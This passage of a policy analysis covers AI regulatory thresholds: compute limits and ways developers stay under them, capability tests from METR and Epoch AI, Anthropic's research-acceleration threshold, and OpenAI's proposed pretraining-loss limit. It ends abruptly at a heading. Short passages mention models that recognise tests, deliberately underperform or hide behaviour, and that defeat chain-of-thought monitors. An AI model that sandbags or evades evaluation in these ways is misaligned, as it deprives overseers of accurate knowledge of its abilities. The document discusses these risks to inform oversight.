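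Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a new network design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup> operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup>. If this is common, the compute needed for a given ability will fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations at roughly the measured rate, but will take longer than the formula predicts to fall within reach of hobbyists' computers.

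There are arguments for both raising and lowering compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. Erben and colleagues, cited in that paper, recommend raising the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it periodically. Barnett argues that the threshold has to come down if a dangerous model becomes possible with less compute.

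They disagree because they want the threshold to do different things. A threshold meant to watch the few most advanced developers should rise as those developers use more compute, while one meant to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon should fall as training gets more efficient. California's law is meant to watch the most advanced developers. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day, and leaves them to future legislation.

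### What Anthropic disclosed

California's threshold falls short even on the first aim. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in many cases considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports, from a clarification on Twitter, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out that training does not explain the low totals.

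The word "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter replying to backslashN thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law, which would make its safety framework and incident reports compulsory. Its smaller models would still not count as frontier models.

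Kaplan also said that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high. One such estimate, in a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Mythos at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The commenter assumed that Anthropic had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, each performing 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second. They would perform 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in three months at 40 per cent of that speed. The arithmetic is right, but it gives what the chips could have done, and an outsider cannot know how many of them Anthropic used for this model or for how long.

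The disclosure is less troubling for Europe, because a model could use half or a fifth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still be well over the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer whose model needed 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2026 could match it with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> about 11 months later.

### Other ways to stay under

A developer can also keep down the training compute counted toward a threshold without inventing a better way to train. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, expanding a smaller one, and using more computation when people use the model. Most developers who use these techniques do so to save money rather than to avoid the law, so a regulator can't assume that only evaders will end up below the threshold.

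Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, usually on material about a particular task. California adds that compute to the original total, but its definitions leave a gap. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the finished model passes the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much compute itself.

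The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave a similar gap, because a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Distillation is a cheaper way to reuse a model. The developer trains a small model on a large model's answers to a great many questions. The small model picks up some of the large one's ability, but its compute total leaves out the operations used to train the large one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

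Model expansion works even if the developer counts everything. Suppose a developer wants a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training. From scratch, that takes 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is over the European threshold. The developer could instead:

1. train a model with 40 billion weights on the first 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>;
2. copy its weights into a network with 200 billion;
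3. train the larger network on the other 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

The total is 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is under the threshold. The expanded model may be slightly worse than one trained from scratch, but the law would treat the two quite differently.

The fourth technique uses more computation when the model is in use, without any extra training. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or try the same problem many times. If it succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87 per cent. This helps most when the user can easily recognise success. It is easy to tell whether a program has broken into a server, but finding the best of 100 essays means reading them all. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> training operations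 in a model that answers straight away might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that does more computation during use. Those figures are an illustration and nobody has measured them, but none of the current thresholds counts computation during use.

The computation used to run a model is hard to police. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. But if making a model dangerous takes an enormous amount of extra computation, users will need large clusters, which governments can watch.

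Spreading training over many small clusters makes it harder to detect but doesn't reduce the number of operations. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 500 H100s do about 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, so 16 such clusters would together reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, if they lost no time exchanging data over the internet. A developer that crossed the threshold this way would be legally obliged to report, but an inspector looking for one huge data centre wouldn't find the clusters. American officials had the same trouble in the 1990s with buyers who linked up ordinary computers.

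Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for the steady traffic that distributed training produces. Each measure would affect more people whose work is of no interest to the regulator.

### Who checks the figure

Developers report their own training compute totals, so a regulator needs a way to check those totals and to find unreported runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the EU, the United States and Britain has established an independent technical way to do either.

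Cloud companies already have records that could be used to check training compute, because they bill customers according to which chips they use and for how long. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Each company's billing records also cover only its own network, so they miss developers who own their chips and those who split a training run between suppliers.

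The H100 already has internal counters that track its operations, which Nvidia designed for debugging. The chip's owner can access them through the firmware, much as a drone's owner can access its height limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

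Self-reporting may be enough when a threshold only triggers further duties. A large company has little reason to lie about its compute to avoid publishing a safety framework, and dozens of employees would know the real figure. It would have a much stronger reason to lie if the law prohibited the training. Barnett's proposal would prohibit it, so the proposal also includes monitored data centres, tracking of new chips and restrictions on research that would make training more efficient. These measures are far more extensive than filing a form with California, but a prohibition would probably need most of them.

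### A cheap first filter

Supporters of these thresholds usually defend compute as an easy way to separate developers worth examining from those who can be left alone, rather than as a measure of danger. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of rated speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s cost about $140 million, and 10<sup>25</sup> cost about $14 million. A university department or a small startup can tell from its budget that the law doesn't apply. If the law used capability tests instead, every developer would have to run them to find out whether it was exempt.

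A filter can also be useful despite some mistakes. A company can contest the EU presumption if its model is harmless, and the Commission can use other grounds to designate a worrying model that the presumption misses. *Beyond Training* is mostly about the gaps in these thresholds, but concludes that they are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look. The thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with a lot of compute are, on the whole, more capable than those trained with little. Hooker, one of the critics cited in the paper, argues that this relationship is too unstable to use. The evidence on efficiency supports this claim over several years, but much less within a single year, when developers are using broadly similar methods.

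The threshold also works better for identifying companies than individual models. There are few leading developers, and each is likely to train a model above the threshold eventually. California's law then covers the company and requires it to report critical safety incidents. On this view, Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for the threshold but does not defeat it, as long as Anthropic has at least one model above 10<sup>26</sup>. If it has none, the law does not cover one of the companies it was most clearly meant to regulate.

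A law's coverage depends on how it combines compute with other criteria. The EU joins them with "or", so it covers models that pass the compute threshold and models that the Commission designates for their abilities or reach. California joins them with "and" for its main duties, which apply only to developers with both a very large model and very large revenue. This spares small companies, but a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train the largest model in the world and owe the public only a high-level report. Adding criteria with "and" narrows a threshold's coverage and still leaves out capable models that fall below it.

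The last argument for thresholds is that governments can change them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the value. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold but sets no formula or timetable. California requires a yearly review, which is an improvement on Washington's handling of the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, but the department in charge can only make recommendations to the legislature.

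California may come to rely less on the threshold. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That would be a true cap, but the announcement doesn't describe how officials would measure self-improvement. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology's first recommendations on whether to change SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure.

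## Can an AI capability be measured well enough to carry a limit?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own thresholds by what a model can do rather than how much compute it took to train. Testers can sometimes prove that a model is above such a threshold, since one clear success may be enough. Proving that a model is below it is harder, and METR's hardest tests are no longer enough on their own to show this for the best models. This is a bigger problem for a cap than for a trigger, because a cautious company can add safeguards early, but obeying a cap early means stopping work that may be harmless.

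### How the companies word their thresholds

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI compares what novices could do with the model to what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. A High model needs safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards for such models during development too.

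Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a biological threshold for models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. A model that crosses it needs stronger protection for its weights and a review of its safeguards before release.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra biological safeguards, including Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The companies had not proved that these models were dangerous, but they could not rule it out.

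The thresholds for AI research concern models that speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI's High level applies to a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is a single model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate, and it is plausible that AI's contribution to research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

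The threshold triggers fairly mild measures. Once Anthropic meets it, the company plans to record all critical AI development and have AI systems search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and public risk reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

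### A trial with 153 novices

A claim such as "this model gives novices real help with a biological weapon" has to go through several steps before anyone can call it true or false:

1. Define a novice, and decide what the novice would use instead of the model.
2. Find a safe substitute for the weapon. Nobody can ask volunteers to make one, so testers choose harmless tasks that need similar laboratory skills.
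3. Assign people at random to work with or without the model.
4. Compare how many succeed.
5. Decide how large a difference counts as real help.
6. Judge what the result implies about actual weapons, and about models newer than the one in the test.

Most company tests replace steps 2 to 4 with written questions, which are quick and cheap. Hong and colleagues ran the full experiment in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on work with viruses. About half could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

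Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant.

Results on the individual tasks suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

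The trial was too small to settle the question, because so few people in either group finished. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the success rates in the two groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs roughly

people = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to reliably detect AI doubling the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

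The result is still useful because it suggests that AI models' high scores on written biology tests overstate how much the models help someone at a laboratory bench. But it applies to the models of mid-2025 and to people with little practice using them. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the companies had already released better models. A regulator who waited for a trial like this before each decision would always be deciding about an old model.

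Steps 5 and 6 are matters of judgement, and a larger trial wouldn't change that. No framework defines "meaningful" as a doubling or any other number.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A written test shows differences between models only while it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that two models that both score 100 per cent may differ a great deal. Models now improve so fast that a test doesn't stay at the right difficulty for long.

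Ho and colleagues dealt with this by combining many tests into one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives every model an ability *C* and every test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

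On an invented test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope parameter *a* of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 scores 50 per cent, and one with an ability of 150 scores 73 per cent. A model at 170 scores 95 per cent, and one at 180 scores 98 per cent. Ten points of ability therefore add 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top. A harder test would separate the two strongest models clearly, and it can share a scale with the easier one as long as some models have taken both.

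Epoch AI publishes scores of this kind as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike pretraining loss, the index reflects any gains from later training. It is also good at showing trends. For example, Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before.

It would work less well as a legal limit. These were three of the leading scores in December 2025:

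| Model | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |

A cap at 152 would fall inside all three intervals, so a regulator couldn't confidently say whether any of these models was above or below it. The best score rose by about 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At that rate, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro covers nearly five months of progress.

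The index is also a poor measure of any particular harm. A model could gain several points by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it measured was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train for them. A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because new test results alter the estimated difficulty of the tests and therefore the estimated abilities of existing models. A company might then exceed a legal limit without having changed its model.

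### When the tests are too easy

METR uses a different scale, based on time. It gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long it took them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

By early 2026 METR was short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In June METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

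Harder tasks take a long time to produce. If METR wanted two people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, it would need 3,200 hours of specialists' time. At $300 an hour, that comes to almost $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

METR published a larger set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is about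 a tenfold increase each year.

The models did worse on tasks where a computer could not check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to the judgement needed to run a research project, but their scores depend on the marker's opinion. A regulator would have to choose between precise scores on tasks that are easy to mark and rougher scores on tasks that matter more.

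*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 on the time scale is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the estimates of how long people take to complete each task, on which the scale depends. Some estimates come from very few attempts, and some are guesses because nobody finished the task. Different assumptions about these times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, so they matter little for forecasting progress. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor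 of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. These larger errors would affect a cap, because it depends on the level of the horizon rather than its trend.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters derived from benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured in their own offices. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because the forecasters converted ECI scores into hours instead of timing the models on METR's tasks. Real office work is also messier than a test. Neither measure is wrong, but the meaning of a "one week" limit would depend heavily on which one the law adopted.

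### Why a low score proves little

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of during a test. Testers write better instructions, give the model tools, and let it use more computation or make more attempts. If they do this badly, the model looks weaker than it is. METR had ten business days of access to each of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 for its pre-release tests, while customers would keep finding better ways to use the models for months.

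Some of those improvements come from tools that companies build around a model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programs that let Anthropic's and OpenAI's models write and run software. It attributes much of the improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 to these programs rather than to better models. Fine-tuning after release improves models further, and anyone can do it if the weights are public.

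A cap would therefore need a margin. Suppose regulators want to stay below a dangerous time horizon, test once, and expect later gains to arrive at the same pace as overall progress. The highest horizon they could allow at the test is

allowed horizon = dangerous horizon ÷ 2<sup>months until the next test ÷ 3.6</sup>

The limit would have to be about a third of the dangerous level with six months between tests, and a tenth with a year between them. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how fast tools alone will improve a given model, but the margin is large under almost any assumption.

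A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or perform below its ability. Testers can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, read its written reasoning where the developer allows it, or train it briefly on the task and see whether its score jumps. These checks catch some cases, but finding no problem is weaker evidence when the model is more capable, because it might be better at hiding what it is doing.

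All these errors make a model look safer than it is. A hard cap would make them worse, because a developer whose product depended on a low score would have little reason to look for a higher one. A car maker has a similar incentive in an emissions test, but an inspector can buy the car and drive it. Outside testers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### A threshold that current models had not met

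Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on the pace of progress, and in the autumn of 2026 the company's estimates of that pace were very close to the threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. It also reports that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

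METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which rounds to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

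Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the matter to investors. In an amended prospectus in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models.

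These statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the threshold can also apply to the company's pace. Anthropic's policy also allows it to count a doubling that it expects. That rule is sensible because measuring a year's progress takes a year, and by then the research that produced the acceleration is over. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously identified an acceleration only afterwards.

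But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A company selling shares also has some reason to advertise fast progress, although Anthropic presented this to investors as a risk. If such a forecast triggers safeguards and turns out to be wrong, it does little harm, because the company has only added them too early. But if a regulator used the forecast to halt a rival's research, the rival would probably challenge the decision in court.

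### What METR found, and what it could publish

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

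The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The estimates varied with the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
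| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who could test only public models would therefore have got about 1.7.

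The threshold also requires someone to work out what caused an acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR called that judgement substantially uncertain, but was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, goes further than her colleagues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her calculation also shows how much the speedup depends on what is measured. If extra compute and better methods had each supplied half of earlier progress, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments,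 so under a simple economic model their labour would have to speed up by the square of three, or nine times. Cotra estimates that the required labour speedup is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten as easy discoveries run out. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times. A threshold of "twice as fast" is therefore much harder to meet if it refers to overall progress than if it refers to researchers' output.

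Most readers can't check these conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The removed material included forecasts for future models, the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, and the analysis of what might slow it down.

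METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are much better than silence because they show readers where the gaps are. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is plausible, but a company could also give it to hide embarrassing evidence.

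### Can informed reviewers replace a number?

If no test can reliably show whether a model exceeds a limit, a regulator could ask people who have seen the evidence to decide. This already happens to some extent. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and added a few tests of its own. Unlike a fixed score, reviewers can give less weight to a saturated test, ask why one result looks odd, and consider the tools that customers are likely to build.

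Reviewers can also reject a bad argument for a conclusion they accept. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

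Officials already use judgement in this way when they estimate a missile's real range or decide whether satellite pictures are "comparable" to a foreign company's. In both cases a government can refuse a licence if the applicant withholds information, and a named department is responsible for the decision.

METR has no such power. It sees what a company agrees to show it, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for its system cards. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Reviews of this depth are also slow. The work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60 per cent in that time.

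METR had wider access for its first Frontier Risk Report. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). One team's assessment of four companies against the same standard is more useful to a regulator than each company's assessment of itself. A law could make such access compulsory and let officials see the redacted pages.

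Judgement of this kind could support a trigger fairly well, because a company that disagrees with the verdict loses little by complying. It would be harder to use for a cap that competitors adopt together. Each company would have to stop because of a finding about its own models, and trust that the reviewers had been as strict with everyone else. Anthropic removed the evidence that would reassure them, to keep it from other developers.

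## Would a shared limit on pretraining loss work?

A computer can calculate a model's pretraining loss to three decimal places without anyone designing tasks or marking answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants competing developers to base a shared limit on it. Such a limit would probably slow the most advanced companies for a while. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, and most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came from that later learning. Companies could also keep inventing better training methods and use them as soon as the limit ended.

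### The proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called on developers to pace the frontier, or slow the most advanced work so that safety measures can keep up. In September 2026, AI companies also agreed to a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that the companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices for safer systems. Altman thought discussing pretraining loss could help with that.

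According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its best models that same month, which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later said came "at a real competitive cost". A company that stops alone loses ground to the others, which is the main reason to want a shared limit.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures and proposed shared limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Developers would stop at an agreed level, based on loss "and other measurements", until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit in the same way.

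Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often detect when someone is testing or training them.

Pachocki did not specify the limit, the details of the milestone or who would judge whether anyone had reached it. Davidmanheim notes that several OpenAI employees told critics this was not yet a specific proposal. But Pachocki seems to want a real stop. "We must establish a stopping point," he told *MIT Technology Review* in December.

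### What the loss measures

A model makes each prediction by giving a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the text has *T* tokens and the model gave them probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>T</sub>) ÷ *T*

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.32, and the loss is the negative of their average, 0.83. More than two-thirds of it comes from the last token. Perplexity is *e*<sup>loss</sup>, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity here is about 2.3, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

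*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is the average number of bits per token that someone with the same model needs to store the text. A model that predicts the text better can therefore compress it into less space. Pachocki argues that most of an AI model's intelligence comes from this simple process of compression, and that surprising new abilities appear mainly when compression improves.

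OpenAI has tracked its loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values. The last column below assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
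|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| The model that began to make breakthroughs in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range Pachocki is worried about | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki singles out a pretraining loss of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolation. A fall of about 0.15 after GPT-4 produced models that solve open problems in mathematics, so he expects "further transformative capabilities" after another fall of 0.06 to 0.08. He says he doesn't know what these will be and that companies may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses one. A loss of 0.70 is the obvious candidate for the first limit, though he doesn't say the limit should be there.

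### Why figures per token mislead

Companies split text into tokens differently. A model that uses shorter tokens has more of them to predict, but each is easier, so its loss per token is lower. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem much closer to any fixed limit.

Here is an invented example with a text of 1,000 bytes (for plain English, about 1,000 characters). Two companies' models predict it equally well, so the negative logarithms add up to 200 for both:

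| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token length | 4 bytes | 2.5 bytes |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.70 per token would stop company B and let company A continue, although their models are equally good. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, because the text has the same number of bytes however a company splits it into tokens. For company A, a limit of 0.70 per token equals 0.175 per byte, which neither company has reached.

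The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text. Each now uses its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code, so Kaplan says that Anthropic's scale and OpenAI's are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret or write new text regularly, because a model trained on the text will predict it too well.

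Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* shows that the measurement itself is practical. He tested 19 models on web pages, code and other material published after their training data ended, and adjusted for token length. He could do this without asking anyone because the models' weights are public. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the test and hand over the probabilities, or let an inspector run it.

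Even on a shared test, the same loss would not indicate the same abilities at every company. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the relationship between loss and performance on later tasks depends mainly on the training data and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and much less on the size of the model. Two developers with different data could therefore reach a loss of 0.70 with models of rather different abilities.

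### The sudden fall in 2026

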